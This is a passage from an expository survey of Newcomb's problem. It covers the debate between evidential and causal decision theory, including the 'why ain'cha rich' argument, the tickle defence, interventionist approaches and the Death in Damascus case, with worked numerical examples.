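Causal decision theorists explain one-boxers' greater wealth differently. Gibbard and Harper concluded in 1978 that if someone predicts behavior well and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis agrees in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He says two-boxers are not rich because "the riches were reserved for the irrational", and there was no million for them to take when they chose. He prefers to say that the Predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since taking one box does not cause the reward.

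Joyce presents the dispute as a conversation between Rachel, who took both boxes and won $1,000, and Irene, who took one box and won the million. Rachel asks Irene why she didn't take the extra thousand, and Irene replies by asking why Rachel isn't rich. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne, 2024) quotes Joyce calling this reply "nonresponsive". Rachel knows why she isn't rich, and her question was about the thousand. Irene could give a better answer, that leaving the thousand made her almost certain of the million. But Rachel would then ask whether leaving it did anything to put the million there, and Irene would have to say no.

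Wells supports the causal explanation with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for people who appear to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month, while Green, who has green eyes, takes both. Blue makes about $1,000,000 a month and Green about $1,000, yet Blue chooses badly, since he leaves $1,000 behind every time. Wells argues that if Newcomb's Predictor scans brains for some property that one-boxers tend to have, that property makes one-boxers rich in the same way that blue eyes make Blue rich.

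The parallel shows that we can't infer good choices from wealth alone, but an evidentialist can still point to a difference between the cases. Wells notes that Blue and Green know the color of their own eyes, so under EDT both should take two boxes, whereas a participant in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what the scan found.

### Which agents to compare

Suppose that 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and the Predictor is right about 90 per cent of each group.

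| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|--|--|--|--|
| One-boxers | 900 people, $1,000,000 each | 100 people, $0 each | $900,000 |
| Two-boxers | 100 people, $1,001,000 each | 900 people, $1,000 each | $101,000 |

One-boxers are $799,000 ahead on average. But two-boxers are $1,000 ahead both among people with a full box and among people with an empty one. Two-boxers do worse overall only because nine in ten of them had an empty box. So the same 2,000 results favour one-boxing if we compare people who chose differently, and two-boxing if we compare people whose boxes had the same contents.

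In his 2021 blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz says that comparing who ends up richer matters only between agents who face the same choice. He imagines giving a dinner at which supporters of CDT order from a five-star menu, while supporters of EDT can choose only between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Nobody would treat the better dinners as evidence for CDT. For Schwarz, two people face the same choice only if everything relevant outside their control is the same, including the contents of the opaque box.

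Ahmed thinks what matters is the information agents have when they choose. Everyone in Newcomb's problem has the same information, so he compares one-boxers with two-boxers regardless of what was in their boxes. In his 2014 book he complains that causalists "just intuit" that it matters what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise, even though people who ignore this consistently do better. Schwarz replies that evidentialists also rely on an intuition, one that costs them a guaranteed $1,000. He admits that he can't justify his way of sorting the cases without assuming what is in dispute, but says that Ahmed can't justify his either.

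In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer, Chloe, try to defend two-boxing to a one-boxer, Erica, while accepting that rational choosers should do well in the long run. Chloe ends up proposing that we should measure the wealth people's choices create and disregard the wealth that was already waiting for them. If the Predictor is 90 per cent accurate, the boxes will hold an average of $101,000 for Chloe, who takes all of it, and $901,000 for Erica, who leaves $1,000 behind.

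Erica protests that her fortune went up by a million. Chloe asks her to suppose that the Predictor had paid the million into her bank account the day before, so that she only had to decide whether to take the $1,000 on the table. Leaving it there would plainly add nothing to her fortune. Erica agrees that this game is the same in every way that matters, but she would still leave the $1,000. She thinks she deserves credit for the million because leaving the $1,000 is evidence that she has it. Her position is consistent, but the bank account version of the game makes it much harder to sympathise with.

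### Why Lewis called it a standoff

Lewis had hoped both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He decided they couldn't, because nobody can construct a problem in which the predictor makes people rich for choosing irrationally by EDT's standard.

Suppose a Predictor announces that it will leave a million dollars for anyone it expects to make the choice that EDT ranks lower, and no million if EDT ranks the choices equally. One-boxing has the higher news value whenever the million is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing, by a margin of more than 0.001. If EDT ranks one-boxing lower, the Predictor rewards one-boxers, so the margin is close to 1 and EDT ranks one-boxing higher. If EDT ranks two-boxing lower, the Predictor rewards two-boxers, so EDT ranks two-boxing higher. If EDT ranks them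 equally, there is never a million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and EDT ranks it higher. EDT therefore can't rank the two choices consistently in this case.

An agent who expects a large enough reward for only one of the choices has an evidential reason to make that choice. Evidentialists can therefore never be in the position of two-boxers in Newcomb's problem, who know in advance that the choice they consider irrational is the one that goes with getting rich. Lewis concluded that one-boxers can consistently think their wealth proves something, and that two-boxers can consistently deny it.

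### Cases in which evidentialists end up poorer

Lewis's proof doesn't rule out other kinds of problem in which followers of EDT do worse on average. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed one in 2008. The Yankees win 90 per cent of their baseball games against the Red Sox. Before each game, a perfect predictor tells an agent whether the agent's bet will win or lose, and the agent must then bet on one of the teams.

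| | "Your bet will win" | "Your bet will lose" |
|--|--|--|
| Bet on the Yankees | gain $1 | lose $2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | gain $2 | lose $1 |

The Red Sox bet is a dollar better after either announcement, so EDT always recommends it. But the Red Sox lose nine games in ten, so an agent who follows EDT loses an average of 70 cents a game. According to Arntzenius, a causal decision theorist will keep betting on the Yankees, because the announcement alone is no evidence about which team will win. That agent gains an average of 70 cents a game.

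Ahmed and Price use the philosopher Michael Dummett's account of when someone can coherently believe in affecting the past to argue that the example is subtly incoherent. They also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. According to Wells, the averages mislead because EDT doesn't recommend the Red Sox before the announcement, and after it we should compare people who have heard the same thing. Among those people, the ones who bet on the Red Sox always do a dollar better.

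Wells adds that CDT doesn't reliably favour the Yankees anyway. Someone who expects to bet on the Yankees and hears that their bet will lose must conclude that the Red Sox will win, which gives them a causal reason to switch.

This answers Arntzenius, but it makes EDT a premise of the argument from riches. The evidentialist now averages only over people with the same information, and Schwarz points out that this average is the expectation that EDT uses. Without that restriction, the argument would just compare who ends up with more money, and it would count against EDT in any case where evidentialists do worse.

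Wells has such a case, designed so that nobody could blame the result on unequal opportunities. A fair coin toss decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, which brings no extra benefit. After the toss, a Predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box and sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the check and the forecast was "free", and off if it holds the invoice and the forecast was "buy". In the other two cases, another coin toss decides whether the light is on. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

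Suppose the Predictor is perfect. If the light is on, buying the box proves that it holds the check, so buying has a news value of $3,000. Taking it for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice, so its news value is about $2,667. If the light is off, taking the box for free proves that it holds the invoice, a loss of $4,000, while buying has a news value of about −$3,667. Either way, an evidentialist who looks will buy a box she could have had for free. She can foresee this, so she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 a round on average. A causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for free whether the light is on or off, and gains $1,000 a round on average.

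Ahmed replied in 2020 that the two agents aren't in the same situation at the start, because they have different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers expect an empty box and one-boxers expect a full one. If that difference makes the comparison unfair, it makes the original argument unfair too.

He also offers his own case, to which Ahmed's reply doesn't apply. An agent sees how a fair coin has landed and says "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has already predicted the agent's plan for heads and for tails, hears the word and guesses how the coin landed. On heads, every theory recommends Up, which pays 40 if the demon guesses correctly and 400 if it doesn't, while Down pays nothing. On tails, EDT recommends Down, with a news value of 44 against 34 for Up. But an agent with this plan says a different word for each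 result, so the demon always guesses correctly and the agent averages 42. A causal theory developed by Gallow recommends Up on tails as well. The demon then learns nothing from the word and has to guess at random, and the agent averages 127.

Weatherson doesn't think this refutes EDT. If the 400 prize were only 50, the evidentialist would still average 42 and the follower of Gallow's theory would average 39.5, though neither theory would change its advice. That prize is available only on heads, and the theories disagree only about what to do on tails. It would be odd if the size of a prize the agent can no longer win settled which theory gives the right advice about tails. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently appeal to average riches.

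### No Difference and the informed onlooker

Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* describes a simpler case, called No Difference, which removes the large prize and leaves only the question of what an agent should pay for good news. The agent must take either the left box or the right box. Each box contains $100 if the Predictor forecast "left" and $10 if it forecast "right". The agent is certain that the forecast is correct.

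Taking the left box has a news value of $100, and taking the right box has a news value of $10. An evidentialist should therefore be willing to pay up to $90 to take the left box rather than the right. A causal decision theorist is indifferent, because both acts have a causal utility of 100c + 10(1 − c) dollars, where c is the agent's credence that each box holds $100.

Most people feel some pull towards the left box. Gallow agrees that taking it is intuitive but thinks the intuition comes from an illusion of control. As the agent leans towards the left box, they should become more confident that the boxes hold $100, so they control what it is rational for them to believe. They can easily mistake this for control over the money.

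To dispel the illusion, he suggests imagining an onlooker who can see into the boxes while a friend chooses. If each box holds $100, the onlooker sees no reason to prefer the left one, and a friend who pays $90 for it wastes the $90. If each holds $10, the friend who pays $90 loses $80 overall. Gallow advises considering how a choice looks from each possible better-informed point of view when the agent knows that the matter is beyond their control.

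An evidentialist can refuse this advice. The onlooker has information that the friend lacks, and if the friend had it too, the boxes would be equally good according to EDT as well. An onlooker who sees $100 in each box and trusts the forecast can also be sure that the friend will go left. When the onlooker thinks that the friend could have had the same $100 for free on the right, they are considering something they are certain won't happen. Causalists think a chooser should consider exactly such possibilities, but evidentialists don't. The test must also be restricted to matters beyond the agent's control, because otherwise onlookers who already knew a student's exam result would all agree that studying was a waste of effort. But this restriction relies on the causal notion of control, which evidentialists think a chooser can do without. Gallow himself expects only causalists to accept the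 lesson.

Wells shows a drawback of refusing by letting people look inside the opaque box before they choose. Once an evidentialist has looked, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. Before looking, she regards that as terrible news, and with a 90 per cent accurate Predictor she should pay up to $799,000 to keep the box closed. If she pays less than that, she is still richer on average than a causalist, so this isn't an argument about wealth. But she is paying to avoid free information that is relevant to her choice, which is hard to defend on any other grounds.

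### Looking foolish without being irrational

Bourne and Caddick Bourne think the taunt was never much of an argument, because each side can taunt the other. The evidentialist asks why the causalist isn't rich, and the causalist asks why the evidentialist, who left $1,000 behind, isn't richer. Both questions are embarrassing, but neither gives the other side a reason it can recognise.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne compare people facing Newcomb's problem to someone who rejects superstition and walks under a ladder, against a friend's advice, then immediately trips and loses their keys down a drain. The walker did nothing wrong but looks ridiculous, because events seem to have proved the friend right. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty is in a similar position, as is a one-boxer who leaves a free thousand behind. A one-boxer who finds the opaque box empty looks the most ridiculous. Bourne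 and Caddick Bourne conclude that Newcomb problems make rational choices look absurd, whichever theory is correct, and that people mistake the absurdity for irrationality.

This account is convincing for Rachel and Irene's conversation, but less so for the cases from Wells and Weatherson, which show that a particular standard of success has consequences its users don't want. An agent standing in front of the boxes still has to choose, and Bourne and Caddick Bourne don't claim to say how.

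### How people choose

Professional philosophers slightly favour two-boxing. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 21 per cent towards one-boxing. The rest gave other answers, including that they didn't know the problem well enough. In the 2020 survey, the figures were 39 and 31 per cent. Two-boxers therefore made up about 60 per cent of those who picked a side in 2009 and 56 per cent in 2020. The later survey covered a wider group of philosophers, so the small drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind.

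The differences between groups are larger. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post on the discussion forum Less Wrong, reports that 19 of 31 specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes and 8 favoured one. Most theists with an opinion favoured one box, while atheists tended to favour two. In a 2012 survey of Less Wrong's own users, 726 favoured one box and 78 favoured two.

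If specialists are better judges of such questions, their preference is some evidence for two-boxing. But 31 people is a small sample, and people who find CDT convincing may be more likely to specialise in a field where many colleagues accept it. Less Wrong's users have read a lot in favour of one-boxing. Intelligent people who understand the problem still disagree, and we can't tell from these figures which of them is right.

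Experiments are also hard to interpret because a choice doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it. The 65 per cent who took one box in Shafir and Tversky's experiment may have been calculating news value, or half believing that they could influence the program, or not caring much about a dollar. Shafir and Tversky's evidence of quasi-magical thinking came partly from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The cooperation rate was 3 per cent when players knew that the other had defected, 16 per cent when they knew that the other had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they didn't know. A causalist will attribute this pattern to Gallow's illusion of control. An evidentialist can reply, much as Ahmed did about learning the causes of one's choice, that knowing the other player's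 move changes the problem.

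## Attempts to remove the link between choice and prediction

EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem only because the choice is evidence about the forecast. Some philosophers think a careful deliberator shouldn't treat the choice as evidence. If they are right, someone who follows EDT should take both boxes too, and nobody needs to decide between the two rules. The idea is easiest to follow in a medical case, where opinion is much less divided than about the boxes.

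### The smoking case

In one hypothetical case, smoking is harmless, but a gene variant causes cancer and, separately, an urge to smoke. Smokers therefore get cancer more often than non-smokers. Someone who would slightly enjoy smoking, but very much wants to avoid cancer, must decide whether to smoke.

Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people carry the gene and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every carrier gets cancer and nobody else does. Eighty per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of non-carriers feel the urge to smoke. Ninety per cent of people with the urge smoke, as do 10 per cent of those without it.

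| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|--|--|--|
| People who feel the urge | 450, of whom 80% have the gene | 50, of whom 80% have the gene |
| People who don't | 50, of whom 20% have the gene | 450, of whom 20% have the gene |
| Everyone | 500, of whom 74% have the gene | 500, of whom 26% have the gene |

Let smoking be worth 5 units of utility and cancer −100. For an agent who goes by the bottom row,

V(smoking) = 5 − 0.74 × 100 = −69

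V(not smoking) = −0.26 × 100 = −26

So EDT seems to advise against smoking. CDT uses the agent's unconditional credence of 0.5 in having the gene, which gives smoking a causal utility of −45 and not smoking one of −50. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, notes that almost everyone thinks the advice not to smoke is wrong. The agent would give up a pleasure without doing anything to prevent cancer.

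### Knowing one's own inclination

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that EDT doesn't give this advice. The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them the urge, and people can tell whether they have the urge. An agent who feels it should use the top row of the table, where 80 per cent of people have the gene whether they smoke or not. Smoking has a news value of −75 and not smoking −80. For an agent who doesn't feel the urge but would still get the small pleasure, the figures are −15 and −20. In both cases smoking is better by 5 units, as it is under CDT.

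Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name "tickle defence" with an agent who feels a tickle in the little finger whenever the Predictor has put the million in the box. An agent who knows whether the tickle is present learns nothing more about the box from the choice. Real tickles of this kind are rare, but Eells thought that a rational agent always has a "metatickle", a proposition describing the agent's own beliefs and desires.

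Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the reasoning in steps. Let C be the common cause, A the act, S the state the agent cares about, and T the metatickle. Eells assumed that C can influence a rational person's act only by way of beliefs and desires. Given T, then, C makes no difference to how probable the act is:

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so given T the act makes no difference to how probable C is. The act was evidence about S only because it was evidence about C. Therefore

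P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

An agent who knows T puts the same probabilities into the formula for V as a causalist puts into the formula for U.

Eells also had to assume that the common cause doesn't work by changing the agent's decision rule. That is reasonable for a gene that produces cravings, but much less so in Newcomb's problem, because a Predictor would want to know whether the agent follows EDT or CDT.

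Lewis accepted that the defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought that decision theory should also advise people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that any decision theory is hard for imperfect agents to apply, and that we should compare the theories at their best. But EDT at its best may not require self-knowledge. Schwarz points out that an agent can always choose the act with the highest expected value given their actual beliefs and desires, without knowing what those are.

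He describes a parallel smoking case. The gene produces a desire so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. The agent has no such desire but doesn't know this. Since every carrier ends up smoking, not smoking would be excellent news, and EDT recommends it. Ahmed has suggested that deliberation would reveal the hidden desire, because an agent who is deciding to smoke becomes confident that they will smoke. Schwarz answers that smoking is still bad news until the agent is certain of smoking, and by then they have already made up their mind and not smoking no longer has a defined news value.

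### A Predictor who foresees changes of mind

Even perfect knowledge of one's own inclinations may not remove the link between choice and prediction. Suppose that half of all participants in Newcomb's problem are initially inclined to one-box and half to two-box, and that 90 per cent of each group follow their inclination. One Predictor always detects the inclination and bases its forecast on that alone. Another also detects signs of who will change their mind, and correctly predicts the choices of 90 per cent of the people in each of the four rows below.

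| Inclination and act | Box full, if the Predictor reads only inclinations | Box full, if the Predictor also foresees changes of mind |
|--|--|--|
| Inclined to one-box, one-boxes | 100% | 90% |
| Inclined to one-box, two-boxes | 100% | 10% |
| Inclined to two-box, one-boxes | 0% | 90% |
| Inclined to two-box, two-boxes | 0% | 10% |

Suppose one Predictor reads only inclinations and another also foresees changes of mind. Each is right about 90 per cent of one-boxers and 90 per cent of two-boxers, so a participant who doesn't know their own inclination gets the same news values from either: $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. If the participant notices an inclination to one-box, the first Predictor has certainly filled the box, and two-boxing is better by $1,000. With the second Predictor, the news values are still $900,000 and $101,000, and EDT still recommends one-boxing.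 Stern says in *The Chances of Choices* that philosophers now widely accept that cases of this kind defeat the tickle defence.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed something similar for smoking, with a gene that also affects whether people carry out their intentions. Ahmed replies that the agent's real options are then trying to smoke and not trying, and that trying isn't evidence of the gene. His reply is plausible for a gene that interferes with people's muscles. It doesn't help with the boxes, because changing one's mind is part of the participant's deliberation, and the final choice is what the participant is trying to evaluate.

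Jeffrey ran into the same difficulty when he revised his own theory to say that agents should make only ratifiable decisions. A decision is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally made it, no other act would have a higher news value. Suppose a participant has finally decided to one-box, and the Predictor foresees decisions but not slips. Taking both boxes by accident would then be no evidence of an empty box, so it would be $1,000 better, and the decision to one-box isn't ratifiable. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, recounts how Jeffrey gave up the proposal because of another of van Fraassen's examples. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever might stop one prisoner from confessing as planned would probably stop the other too, so the act is still evidence about the other prisoner after the decision is final. Sobel finds the example far-fetched but thinks its mere possibility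 defeats the rule.

### How far deliberation can go

Huttegger defends a more modest version of the tickle defence, in which the agent gains self-knowledge gradually while deliberating. EDT favours one-boxing whenever the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, so deliberation has to shrink this difference below 0.001 for EDT to favour two-boxing.

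The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued in 1982 that an evidentialist's deliberation might never fully settle the choice. In his model, the agent leans towards whichever act currently has the higher news value, and the correlation between act and prediction fades as the agent becomes nearly certain of either act. An undecided evidentialist first leans towards one-boxing. As one-boxing becomes nearly certain, the correlation weakens until the million is only 0.001 more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing, and the two acts have equal news value. Leaning any further would make two-boxing look better and push the agent back, so the agent stays almost sure to one-box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

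Huttegger thinks the agent has no reason to stop there, because they may still have more to learn when the acts are tied. In his model the agent keeps learning about their own attitudes, the correlation keeps shrinking, and the agent always ends up two-boxing. He grants that this works only for agents who act "with integrity", meaning that only their credences, their values and a decision rule they endorse influence their choice. It can fail if the agent believes the Predictor knows more about how they decide than they do. This weakens the defence, because that is the normal situation in Newcomb's problem. Neal's statistical Predictor, for example, may use brain volume or a gene variant that participants know nothing about.

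Sobel also worries that deliberation might remove the correlation and still lead to the wrong act. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that whenever there is popcorn, the screen flashes a message too brief to notice consciously, and that he would go to the lobby only under its influence. Going would therefore be a sign of popcorn, so EDT recommends going. The more he expects to go, the more confident he becomes that there is popcorn, until he is nearly certain of it whether he goes or not. His act is then no longer evidence of popcorn, but he has persuaded himself to go even though his original evidence indicated that the vendor had sold out. This can't happen in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever the agent's credence about the prediction. Where neither act is dominant, the agent's final credence matters,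 and Khan shows that it can depend on the route that deliberation takes.

### Choices as interventions

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed a different way to break the link, which doesn't require self-knowledge. It relies on causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Newcomb's problem needs four nodes: the agent's disposition, the forecast, the choice and the payoff. The disposition causes both the forecast and the choice, and these together cause the payoff:

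disposition → forecast → payoff

disposition → choice → payoff

There is no arrow between the forecast and the choice, because neither causes the other.

The Causal Markov Condition connects such graphs with probabilities. As Stern puts it, two variables must be probabilistically independent unless one directly or indirectly causes the other, they share a cause, or both cause something whose value we have already taken into account. As an example of the last exception, an empty fuel tank and a flat battery are normally independent, but once we know that the car won't start, finding fuel in the tank makes a flat battery more likely. The condition assumes that the graph includes every common cause.

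The forecast and the choice share a cause, so the condition allows them to be correlated. Now add an intervention, a node that has an arrow into the choice and no arrows coming into it. It can set the choice to one-boxing or two-boxing whatever the agent's disposition. We can trace each route from the intervention to the forecast:

intervention → choice ← disposition → forecast

intervention → choice → payoff ← forecast

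On each route between the intervention and the forecast, two arrows meet head to head, at the choice or at the payoff. The intervention and the forecast therefore have no common cause, and neither causes the other. Both affect the payoff, but the agent hasn't learned the payoff yet. By the Causal Markov Condition they are independent, so the probability that the box is full is the same whichever way the agent intervenes. Intervening to two-box has a news value $1,000 higher than intervening to one-box, the same margin that CDT finds between the ordinary acts.

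Randomised trials work in the same way. Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* imagines that people who take a certain substance get a disease less often, but only because health-conscious people both take it and exercise more. If researchers decide who takes the substance, taking it is no longer evidence of exercise, and the correlation with the disease disappears.

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek conclude that much of the debate between EDT and CDT is misplaced. Both theories can calculate V in the same way, but EDT calculates it for the event of one-boxing and CDT for an intervention that brings it about. In *Decision and Intervention* (2019), Stern quotes their view that the dispute reflects "a substantive difference about the causal processes at work" when someone decides. Stern adds that they take no stand on whether agents should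 think of themselves as intervening.

### Ignoring evidence of being predictable

Participants in Newcomb's problem have good reason to think they are not intervening. An intervention is independent of the forecast, so a participant who expects to intervene must believe the Predictor can't foresee their choice. But participants know the Predictor has been right about nearly everybody else, and they have no reason to consider themselves exceptions.

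According to Stern, a two-boxer could respond that a choice is genuine only if it is an intervention, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the participant should be confident that they aren't making a genuine choice, but should set that possibility aside and choose as if they were.

Suppose a participant has 1 per cent credence that they are intervening, whichever act they perform, and that if they are, the box is equally likely to be full or empty. If they are not, the Predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. One-boxing then has an overall news value of $985,100 and two-boxing $15,900. On this approach, the participant should still take both boxes, ignoring their 99 per cent credence that they are not intervening. Causalists also discount the evidence that the choice provides, but under Lewis's version of CDT they can do so while fully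 accepting that they are predictable.

Schwarz doubts that suitable interventions exist. The Predictor may be fallible only because it has an imperfect view of a disposition that completely settles the choice. Nothing outside the disposition then influences the choice, so nothing could serve as an intervention. Yet the agent still has to decide, as would a robot whose program settles what it does. If there is an outside influence, it might be random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles. These would count as interventions in the technical sense, but not as something the agent does.

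### Causally independent but linked in credence

Stern raises two further objections, which apply even if every choice is an intervention. The first is that an agent may have exotic evidence, which is evidence about something the choice will causally influence. Such evidence can make an intervention evidence about things it doesn't affect. Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends the graphical approach to these cases. The second objection also applies to ordinary choices. The Causal Markov Condition is plausible for objective probabilities, but EDT uses the agent's credences, which can link two variables that the agent knows to be causally unconnected.

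Stern's example involves two meteorologists and two events, rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai on the same day. Both meteorologists treat the events as independent. The pessimist gives each a chance of 0.8, while the optimist gives each a chance of 0.4. Someone knows that one of the two is right and considers them equally likely to be the one, so their credence in bad air is 0.6. Then they look out of a window in New Orleans and see rain. This favours the pessimist, whose probability of being right rises to

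(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

Their credence in bad air should now be 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67. Rain in New Orleans has become evidence about the air in Shanghai, although neither affects the other and they share no cause.

Stern notes that the example works just as well with rain and the winner of the next World Cup, so it does not depend on a hidden common cause in the weather. One could also try to avoid the problem by refusing to average the two forecasts into a single credence, but Stern answers that averaging is at least sometimes reasonable. For example, someone who considers a coin equally likely to be fair or two-headed may surely have credence 0.75 in heads.

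Schwarz gives a starker version, and we can apply its figures to the boxes. Suppose the agent is evenly divided between two hypotheses. On the first, there is a 0.9 chance that the agent will intervene to one-box and an independent 0.9 chance that the box is full. On the second, both chances are 0.1. Intervening to one-box is strong evidence for the first hypothesis, and raises the credence that the box is full from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Intervening to two-box lowers it to 0.18. The news values of one-boxing and two-boxing are therefore $820,000 and $181,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing even though the agent is certain that the choice is an intervention.

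Stern's first response, in *Interventionist decision theory* (2017), was to return to Lewis's formula and use causal models as the dependency hypotheses. The agent weights each model by an unconditional credence, so it no longer matters that an act is evidence for one model over another. This gives the causal verdict, but Schwarz observes that it also makes the interventions redundant. We can treat "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as two models, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each, whether or not the choice is an intervention. The result is essentially CDT, so the two rules are no closer to each other than before.

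### Chances that favour neither option

In *The Chances of Choices* Stern tries again to keep EDT's rule. He proves that two variables which are independent under every hypothesis stay independent in the agent's credences if all the hypotheses give one of the variables the same chance. Suppose each hypothesis gives X the chance c. Write αᵢ for the agent's credence in hypothesis i, and Pᵢ(Y) for the chance of Y according to that hypothesis. Then the agent's credence in X given Y is

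Σ αᵢ × c × Pᵢ(Y) / Σ αᵢ × Pᵢ(Y) = c

If the chance of one-boxing in the box example is changed from 0.9 on one hypothesis and 0.1 on the other to 0.5 on both, one-boxing is no longer evidence for either hypothesis. The credence that the box is full stays at 0.5, and two-boxing has the higher expected payoff, $501,000 against $500,000.

Stern considers two principles that would guarantee this. Chance transparency requires an agent who makes a genuine choice to be certain of the chance of each option, whatever that chance is. He connects it with the idea that people know what they are about to do without observing themselves. Chance indifference requires every option to have the same chance, so that nothing beforehand inclines the agent toward any of them. Transparency is enough for Newcomb's problem, and Stern needs indifference only to deal with exotic evidence as well.

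Indifference captures a common feeling that a choice is really ours only if nothing has pushed us towards it. But upbringing, genes and personality incline people all the time, and a statistical Predictor relies on these inclinations. In Neal's first example, 80 per cent of the population belong to a category in which only one person in twenty one-boxes. By any ordinary reckoning, a member of this category has a chance of one-boxing nowhere near one half, so Indifference implies that no one in the category makes a genuine choice.

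Transparency is less demanding but fails in Neal's impersonal problem, where participants don't know whether 80 or 20 per cent of people one-box. A participant who regards themselves as typical is uncertain about the chance that they will one-box, and this uncertainty makes their choice evidence about the box. To satisfy transparency, they would have to stop regarding themselves as typical, although they have no evidence that they are unusual.

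Someone who already accepts two-boxing can adopt either principle as an account of what it is to see oneself as choosing. Stern gives evidentialists no independent reason to adopt either, and doesn't claim to. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, a 2026 summary for general readers, he allows that the constraints may be too demanding as conditions on choice. He says this objection sounds like "the beginnings of a novel argument against causal-decision-theoretic recommendations". If an agent must be unpredictable to reconcile the two rules, predictable agents still have to pick one.

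### Changing a population's decision theory

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) uses causal models to measure how well decision theories perform. Each variable in a model has an equation that shows how its causes determine it. Sjölander adds a variable for the decision theory an agent follows and another for the agent's beliefs about the situation, which keeps those beliefs separate from the objective probabilities. A theory's score is the average utility that would result if a policy-maker made the whole population follow it, perhaps through education.

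In the smoking case above, causalists would all smoke and average −45. If evidentialists all abstained, they would average −50, because abstaining does not change how many people have the gene. Sjölander proves that CDT never scores lower than EDT when agents have correct beliefs and their decision theory affects their utility only through their acts. A defender of Eells could object that these evidentialists consider only the act and ignore their own urges.

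In Newcomb's problem the decision theory can also affect utility through the forecast, since the Predictor may notice signs of how someone reasons, such as eye movements or brain activity. Let Δ be the amount by which making everyone follow CDT rather than EDT would raise the probability of a two-boxing forecast. Causalists take both boxes and evidentialists take one, so

average for CDT − average for EDT = $1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000

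CDT does better if Δ is below 0.001, and EDT does better if it is above. A Predictor who looks only at birthplace and height has a Δ of zero, which puts causalists $1,000 ahead. If the Predictor responds to people's reasoning strongly enough that Δ is 0.5, evidentialists are $499,000 ahead.

The comparison of news values also used the figure 0.001, but for the correlation between the act and the forecast. A Predictor can be highly accurate, and so create a strong correlation, without responding at all to a change in how people decide. The usual description of Newcomb's problem gives the Predictor's accuracy but not Δ, so opposite policies can be best for two Predictors with the same record.

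Sjölander also proposes "personal decision theory", in which agents maximise the utility they expect for themselves, not the average effect of an act on the population. Suppose that smoking suits 60 per cent of people and not smoking suits the rest. If everyone does what is best on average, 60 per cent get what suits them, but if everyone knows what suits them and acts on it, everyone does. In Newcomb's problem the theory recommends two-boxing, like CDT. It is unclear how new the theory is, because Lewis's dependency hypotheses already concern what would follow from the particular agent's acts.

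The score is relevant to a policy-maker deciding which theory to teach, and a causalist can accept it for that purpose. CDT recommends teaching people EDT early enough to make the Predictor fill more boxes, just as it recommends resolving to one-box before the Predictor's examination. It still recommends that a participant who chooses after the examination take both boxes.

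## Predictors that make every choice look like a mistake

A causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem doesn't need to work out what the Predictor forecast, because two-boxing is $1,000 better either way. In some other cases neither act dominates, and which act has the higher causal utility depends on the agent's credence about the forecast. That credence depends on what the agent expects to do. This can lead to decision instability, in which leaning towards one act gives the agent reason to prefer another.

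### Death in Damascus

The best-known example comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), which takes the story from a play by Somerset Maugham. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death at his door, because the appointment was in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, which was filled in weeks earlier from highly reliable predictions and which he can't change now. He will die if he is in the city named in the book and survive if he is in the other one.

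Count survival as 1 and death as 0, and suppose the man has no other preference between the cities.

| | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits in Damascus |
|--|--|--|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1 | 0 |

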